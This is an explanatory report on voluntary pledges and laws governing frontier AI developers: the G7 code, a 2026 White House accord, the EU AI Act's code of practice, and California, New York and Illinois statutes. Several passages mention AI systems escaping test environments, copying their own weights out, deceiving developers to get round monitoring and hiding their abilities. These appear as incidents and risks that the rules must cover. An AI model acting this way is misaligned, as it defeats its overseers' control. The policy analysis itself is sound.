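The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through talks known as the Hiroshima process. Its 11 commitments cover subjects such as risk management, data protection, technical standards and transparency. Companies do not sign the code, unlike the White House commitments, but since February 2025 they have been able to answer a questionnaire from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes the answers. The questions cover seven areas, including how a company identifies risks, secures its systems and handles incidents.

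Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round. Readers can compare their answers to the same question, which is difficult with safety frameworks because each company organises its own differently. But the OECD does not audit the answers for accuracy, and a company that ignores the questionnaire faces no penalty.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

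The companies initiated the 2026 Accord. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg discussed concerns about AI regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner in September, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). He then spoke to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles that the major companies could accept, and circulated a draft to other executives. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Accord the following week. Its title reflects an order Trump issued the same day, which told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

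The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, but they mean the same signatory. Elon Musk signed as the founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

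Each company promised four layers of control:

1. *Internal controls* monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways".
2. *An internal team* checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An independent external auditor or evaluator* also assesses whether the controls work.
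4. *An independent committee of the board* receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Suppose a model in training connects to an outside computer without permission. The monitoring in the first layer should detect the connection. If the alert goes unread for two days, the internal team should find out why and correct the procedure. The auditor could then stage a similar event to test the correction and report the result to the board committee. The example is realistic because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording on hacking to those incidents.

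The Accord contains no equivalent of the Seoul thresholds and no promise to delay a dangerous model. A company could operate all four layers as intended and still decide to accept a high risk. The agreement creates no legal duty or penalty, as the National Law Review points out, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor and does not require companies to publish the audits. Some of the measures were not new. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee, and Anthropic had already promised regular outside reviews of its procedures.

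The signatories did not initially set any dates. In October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, formally began a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its chair, Jay Clayton, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, were to run a working group on the Accord. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents or inadequate correction. However, they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, so it is unclear what they would do about such failures.

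Task force members met the companies on 3 December and announced a timetable. CNA (2026) quotes the White House's statement, whose wording is stronger for some milestones than for others.

| Milestone | Wording | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | "agreed" | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor | "agreed" | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for implementing internal controls | "agreed" | 31 December 2026 |
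| Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | "committed" | 31 January 2027 |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "will aim" | 31 January 2027 |

Companies have committed to hiring an auditor by the end of December, but only to trying to have their board committees meet by the end of January. The weaker commitment matters because the committee is supposed to make managers act on bad news from the other layers. The White House's statement gives no date for a completed audit, and the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the minimum standards are due. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, Political Wire (2026), quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft" to the nonbinding agreement. The deadlines at least allow outsiders to tell whether a company is late. All five were still in the future on 4 December.

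On the accountability test, it is clear who owes the duty under the White House and Seoul pledges, because named companies made them, but the Hiroshima code binds no company. Outsiders can check whether a company met a deadline more easily than they can judge the quality of a framework or control. Companies disclose evidence through published frameworks and answers to the OECD, but under the Accord, auditors need only report to the company's own board. Officials, journalists and campaigners can criticise a company, but none can issue a binding ruling that it broke its promise. The usual consequence of a broken promise is embarrassment, unless a court or regulator finds under general law that the promise misled someone.

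### Do pledges prepare the way for law or delay it?

Supporters of pledges can point to their speed. The companies drafted and signed the Accord in about a week, while Congress remained deadlocked over AI. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods before a government prescribes one, and can apply across countries with different legal systems. Pledges also spread a common vocabulary. The Seoul signatories, including companies that had never dealt with the White House, reaffirmed a list of good practices that closely follows the eight White House commitments.

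A pledge can also serve as a draft for legislation. Several later laws require developers to publish safety frameworks, a practice the Seoul commitments helped spread. According to the Accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The National Law Review therefore suggests that the Accord may matter more as a model for regulation than as regulation itself. Congress could require the four layers and leave a regulator to set minimum standards for auditors. If the companies meet their deadlines, legislators will be able to see what the layers cost and whether the auditors find anything.

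The case against pledges is that they make legislation seem less urgent. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the Accord as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start", but he had begun work on it after a conversation about concerns over regulation, which is consistent with companies writing codes partly to avoid laws.

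The record since 2023 does not show that pledges caused the delay. The Biden administration issued its executive order three months after the first commitments, so the commitments did not stop it from acting. Congress was so divided that it might well have failed to pass a law on frontier safety even without the pledges. The objection is stronger against the Accord, because Trump offers self-policing as a reason not to regulate.

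Governments could reduce this risk by setting a date on which legal duties would replace a pledge, but none of the four pledges has one. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulation took effect, so companies that preferred the commitments had no reason to speed it up.

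## How do codes and technical standards become legal duties in the European Union?

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union (EU) AI Act has imposed legal duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them. The Act describes the extra duties for the most capable models in a few lines and leaves the detail to a code of practice and, eventually, to technical standards. Few other places have gone this far. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described most risk management as still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were beginning to write some practices into law.

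### Which models carry the heavier duties

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. The Act calls a company that supplies such a model in the EU a "provider". Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers have additional duties if their models carry "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale.

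Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. A model twice as large, trained on the same text, would need 1.8 × 10^25 and exceed it. The threshold applies to the cumulative total, so later rounds of training also count.

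A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities do not present one (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the computing limit as a systemic risk, and can change the limit as hardware and algorithms improve. It needs both options because computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a more efficient method could produce the same capability with less computation. Making a model open-source does not remove the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

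Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The wording does not say how thorough any of this must be.

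### From draft to legal duty

The EU fills these gaps through co-regulation, in which the law sets the goal and industry helps write the detailed rules. Article 56 gives the job of encouraging codes of practice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Independent experts led the drafting, with Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chairing the three working groups on safety and security. Companies, academics and civil society groups commented on successive drafts. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to respond in writing to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The experts collected comments on the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) through a survey, the working groups and separate workshops for providers.

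The final version of the code came out on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, then confirmed that the code was adequate. A provider signs by sending the Commission a form. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty.

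A company's legal duties still come from the Act after it signs the code, and following the code is a recognised way to show that it has met them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore act against a company that had followed the code, though it would have to explain why a document it had endorsed was not enough. A company that signed and then skipped a promised evaluation would be in a weaker position, because it would have lost its main evidence of compliance.

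Providers that do not sign the code have the same duties under the Act. They must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a provider could compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that these providers may receive more requests for information, since the AI Office will know less about how they work.

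### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. The company said it supported AI safety but thought that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright chapter was an overreach.

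Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The code does go beyond the Act in at least one respect, because it makes outside evaluation the normal rule, whereas the Act's preamble allows a provider to test its model internally or through independent outsiders. But Meta was free to reject that rule and prove its compliance in another way. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list of signatories. Article 55 still applies to any of these companies that supplies a covered model in the EU.

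### What the safety and security chapter requires

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Much of the chapter resembles the companies' own safety frameworks, but signatories have less freedom to choose what their frameworks cover.

*The framework.* Each signatory must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. OpenAI must therefore define tiers for manipulation, and Anthropic must define them for cyberattacks, although their own frameworks have no separate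 thresholds for those risks.

The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of its approval, and later receives every update with an explanation of what changed and why. At least once a year, the company must review whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The company can still rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but the result must be "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues define that as going beyond best practice, which they define as what providers accept as the best methods available. The standard could therefore fall if all the leading companies became less careful.

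A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and attackers can defeat safeguards. Suppose a company decides not to release a model without stronger safeguards once the model can complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks. The model completes 34%, but the company's earlier tests have understated performance by up to eight percentage points. The true figure could be as high as 42%, so the company should act as if the model had reached the 40% threshold.

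If the risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, the code contains no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. The company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, however. It could argue that its model adds little to the danger from models already on the market, and the AI Office would have to decide whether that argument was good enough under the Act.

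Before releasing a model, the company must give the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can see some of what the model did. It also describes the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. Companies must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, or sooner if something undermines their judgement that the risks are acceptable.

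A company can submit the report to the AI Office as late as the day of release, and the office does not have to approve it first. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. Companies publish only summaries, with sensitive details removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

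*External evaluation.* Independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, must test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier "reference" model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the company must foresee no materially different danger. The reference can be a model released before July 2025, which may never have gone through the code's full assessment.

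The second exception applies if the company searches early for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. The code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is sensible while few laboratories can test for biological or nuclear risks, but it gives a company little reason to help more laboratories develop that ability. After release, the company must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the first exception.

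Companies must protect unreleased models against insiders and against outside attackers who have about ten skilled professionals, several months and up to €1 million. They must also guard against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. A company need not take these measures for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

The deadline for a first report of a serious incident depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

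| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

If a company learned on 1 March that its model had copied its weights to an outside computer, it would have to report this by 6 March. It would then have to send an update at least every four weeks. If it resolved the incident on 20 April, its final report would be due by 19 June. The deadlines also apply when the company only thinks it reasonably likely that its model caused the harm. Near misses have no reporting deadline, but they matter for the company's own risk assessment.

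### What technical standards add

Codes of practice are a temporary solution in the Act. Article 53 lets providers rely on them "until a harmonised standard is published". The European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one has a presumption of conformity, so the authorities must treat it as meeting the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Signatories of the code do not have this presumption.

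Other well-known standards have less legal effect in the EU. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks, and review and correct its own procedures. An accredited auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The certificate covers the management system, not the model, so an organisation could release a dangerous model and still keep its certificate.

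The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also from 2023, is guidance that an organisation can adopt in whole or in part. It groups risk management work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify organisations that use it. Samwald and colleagues accept that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same topics as the code, so work done under either document could still be useful evidence.

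| Route | What it covers | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised European standard | The duties it addresses | Presumption of conformity |
| Code of practice | Duties of general-purpose model providers | Recognised way to show compliance |
| Provider's own method | Whatever the provider proposes | Commission assesses whether it is adequate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's management system | None by itself |
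| NIST framework | An organisation's risk management | None by itself |

A harmonised standard for general-purpose models still seems distant. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI Act standards on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. That work ran late, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the duties for those systems. The EU agreed to a postponement in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Standards for frontier models may be harder to write, because testing methods change faster than standards committees usually work. For now, the code fills the role that the Act eventually intends for standards.

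### The Commission's powers

The Commission's new powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. They initially apply to newer models. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

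The Commission would normally start an investigation under Article 91, which lets it demand a provider's safety documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If this information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts for the evaluation and ask for access to the model, including its source code. In 2026 the Commission requested information, and a dispute arose over models still in testing.

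Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk when the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request can be fined. The Commission acts through the provider under this article, although Stan's headline refers to blocking access to the market.

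The Act gives the Commission a general power to request measures that bring a provider into compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and representatives in the EU. Oddly, the provision does not mention Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. If a company tested its model badly, the Commission would instead have to find a serious risk through its own evaluation, show that a restriction was necessary, or fine the company for breaking the Act. These powers are probably sufficient, but a company's lawyers could argue about the omission.

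If the provider offers to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that offer legally binding and close the case. This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the company's side before imposing a fine. It takes into account the commitments the company made under the code when setting the amount. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

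On the accountability test, the Act places the duty on the provider. The code makes some duties easy to check, such as reporting deadlines, but what counts as "acceptable" risk or "appropriate" safeguards is open to dispute. The AI Office receives the full evidence, while the public receives a summary. The Commission judges compliance, subject to review by the court, and can impose fines or seek a model's withdrawal. The Act is therefore fully enforceable, and the code gains some of that force by showing what compliance looks like.

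### Did industry weaken the code?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the drafting process gave AI companies privileged access. Providers did have their own workshops, and parts of the final text are weaker than they might have been. The chairs' note to the second draft mentions key performance indicators, which would have helped outsiders tell whether a company had carried out a measure, but the final safety chapter has none. The limits on publication and the exception for companies that cannot find an external evaluator also suit providers.

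It is harder to show that lobbying caused these changes. The chairs may have dropped the indicators to simplify the code, since they said in the second draft that its parts did not yet fit together well and that later versions should be easier to understand. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft with leading companies' existing commitments and practices, but similarity to what companies already do does not prove that they captured the process. A measure that matches current practice may require little change at first, but it makes the practice harder to abandon.

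The code also kept its main requirements, that signatories must send a regulator unredacted reports and must not proceed with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. The White House Accord of 2026 contains neither rule. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that the code was not simply what industry wanted. Companies probably won concessions on how much they must publish and how easily others can check their work. Those concessions matter for accountability even if the central duties remain.

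### Can the AI Office enforce it?

The objection about staff is more serious. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but that included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also promotes the use of AI. Only some of its staff could tell whether a test for biological-weapon risk was well designed. If 12 providers each released three covered models a year and updated each report once, the office would receive 72 reports a year, including updates, or nearly three every two weeks. Each would contain technical evidence from a company that knew the model far better than the officials did.

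The Act reduces the AI Office's workload. Providers must produce the evidence themselves, the scientific panel can flag models that need attention, and the Commission can hire experts for an evaluation. The office also has few companies to supervise, so it could study the most capable models closely and give less attention to the rest. It still needs enough specialists of its own to choose the right outside experts and recognise a weak argument. Without those specialists, a company that claims its risks are acceptable can carry on, because it needs no approval before release and the office has to find the flaw in its case. Even with more staff, the office may not see the full report on a model until customers are already using it.

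## What do US state laws compel developers to do?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier safety, but California, New York and Illinois have. All three states require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue a developer that does not. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws follow the same model and take effect on 1 January 2027.

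### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was stricter, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics objected to its new liability for harms caused by AI and its requirements that developers be able to shut down their models and that cloud companies identify their customers. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, follows that advice. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch".

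*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account of the reasoning behind SB 53. If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. On this view, the law should be judged partly by whether it helps legislators write a better one.

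### Who is covered, and by what

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the law's threshold. Later training also counts, so another 2 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning would bring the model within the law.

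The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates.

| Under SB 53 | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
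| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing protected whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

As the last row shows, a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law, but SB 53 provides no civil penalty for doing so.

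Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The list excludes manipulation of large populations, which the EU's code covers.

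A large developer must publish its report on a new model by the day it releases the model. The report must summarise the company's risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Delays like those in reporting on Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could now lead to a penalty, if the model was above the threshold and its developer was large. SB 53 exempts releases that serve mainly to evaluate a model. A developer might claim this exemption for an "experimental" release, but the claim would be hard to sustain for a product open to the general public.

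The ban on false statements covers the reports and anything else a developer states about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, including in a blog post or an interview. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A chief executive who relied on a test result that later proved wrong would probably be safe, but one who announced that the company had completed tests it had skipped would not.

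### The company writes the rule

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- applying safeguards when a model reaches them;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
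- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that staff carry all this out;
- managing risks from the internal use of its models, including models that get round oversight.

The statute requires the company to comply with whatever it has written, but does not set a threshold or prescribe a safeguard. Failure to comply is a violation and can lead to a lawsuit, whereas before the company risked only its reputation.

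This resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no agency has to approve the framework. The company must review the framework once a year and can change it at any time, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. A developer could legally weaken its required framework as thoroughly as Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

SB 53 also does not require a company to use its voluntary policy as its legal framework. The company could publish a modest document for the state and make its more ambitious promises elsewhere. Those promises would still fall under the ban on misleading statements, but the state could not penalize the company merely for failing to keep them.

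### Does the law reward vagueness?

Two hypothetical large developers have models that can find serious software flaws without help. In its framework, Firm A promises to give an outside laboratory ten working days to attack the safeguards before each release, and to hold the model back if more than two of 100 attacks succeed. Firm B promises "appropriate" outside testing and safeguards "proportionate to the risk".

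Each firm then gives the laboratory six days, learns that five of the 100 attacks succeeded, and releases its model anyway. Firm A has broken its framework twice, and the Attorney General could prove it with the testing dates and the laboratory's report. If a court counted two violations, the penalty could reach $2 million. To win against Firm B, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that six days of testing was not appropriate and that a 5% failure rate was out of proportion to the risk, probably with expert witnesses on both sides.

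Firm A could also have complied by rewriting its promise before the release, changing ten days to five and two successful attacks to five. It would then have had 30 days to publish the change, so customers could have been using the model for weeks before anyone outside the firm read the weaker rule.

So the law exposes Firm A to more risk than Firm B for the same conduct because Firm A was more precise, and a cautious lawyer would advise Firm A to write like Firm B. There are three replies to this objection.

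California's SB 53 sets minimum contents for the framework a company must publish. If a company left out thresholds altogether, its framework would not comply, and the Attorney General could sue on that ground alone. But SB 53 requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each subject, so a loose description may well be enough. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), from Stanford Law School, compares the statute with ten principles of AI governance and finds only partial or vague alignment. Those principles include matters SB 53 was not written to address, such as data stewardship, so the result reflects the law's narrow scope more than its quality.

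Publicity puts a second pressure on developers. Anyone can compare Firm A's framework with Firm B's, and bodies such as the Future of Life Institute already grade companies on these documents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* praises the combination of yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a "continuous feedback loop". But it overstates the law when it describes the standard for catastrophic risk as a duty of care that courts can evaluate. The legislature mentioned "due care" in its findings, but no operative section of SB 53 requires it, so a company with a weak framework still complies if it follows that framework.

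Customers and insurers may also push developers to write more precise frameworks. Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, expected the law to affect most New York businesses through their checks on suppliers. A bank considering Firm B's model could ask what "appropriate" testing meant and choose another supplier if the answer was poor. An insurer could charge more to cover a developer whose promises it could not test. Both effects are plausible, but they depend on buyers who read frameworks closely and have alternatives.

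The objection seems right about the direction of the incentive, but it is easy to exaggerate how strong that incentive is now. An extra $2 million in potential fines means little to a company with billions in revenue, so the fines alone give Firm A little reason to use vague language. Bad publicity from a state lawsuit probably matters more. The problem would grow if California raised the fines but still let companies choose their own standard.

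### Incidents and whistleblowers

Incident reports and whistleblowers are supposed to reveal what actually happened, beyond the plans a company describes in its framework. Under SB 53 a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

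The definition is narrow. It covers four events:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

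If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, a company that follows the EU's code would have five days to report the theft. In California, the company would probably not have to report it, even though the thieves could use the model later. Only the fourth reportable event does not require actual harm, and under its last condition the company itself judges whether the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

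Vague wording has caused trouble elsewhere. Commenting on a federal proposal that uses the same phrase, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed to a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after that law passed, companies still had no settled definition of the incidents they had to report.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without company names, beginning on 1 January 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it prevents customers and journalists from finding out which developer had an incident.

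SB 53 also protects employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee can ask a court for an urgent order and may recover legal fees. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

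SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed the eligible group. "Illusion" is too strong, because SB 53 preserves every employee's right under general California law to report a violation. The gap in protection is for other employees who report dangers that break no rule. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed that a model was hiding its abilities might have no violation to report if the company's framework did not address the problem.

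### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that replaced its text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Both states copied California's thresholds, ten subjects and definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word.

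| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

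The difference in reporting deadlines is larger than it looks, because the time limits start from different events. If engineers had good reason to suspect an incident at 9 a.m. on 1 March but confirmed it on 6 March, the company would have to report it in New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on 4 March. A company that dated its discovery from the confirmation could wait until 21 March to report it in California.

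New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, which gives the attorney general a better argument against Firm B. The larger addition is an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. The office could, for example, specify what a detailed description must contain. It would find it harder to justify setting a maximum level of risk, since the statute does not contain one.

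From 1 January, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, so companies already active there must register before that date. The statement identifies the company's owners and contacts but contains no evidence about safety. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The companies also pay the costs of administering the law, so the new office has funding that doesn't depend on yearly budget negotiations.

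Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that outsiders can compare them. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, the official who can sue. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal whistleblower duties among the law's distinctive features, but California already required the same anonymous channel and monthly updates, and Illinois left out California's rule on the burden of proof.

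### What a violation could cost

The EU AI Act would allow a maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue, or $600 million, for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. That developer takes in California's maximum of $1 million in about 26 minutes, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois allow for a repeat violation in about 79 minutes. To reach $600 million, California would have to prove 600 violations and New York 201, and each state would have to win the full penalty every time.

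A fixed maximum penalty takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies it covers. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a developer's revenue if it earns $500 million, but 0.005% if it earns $20 billion.

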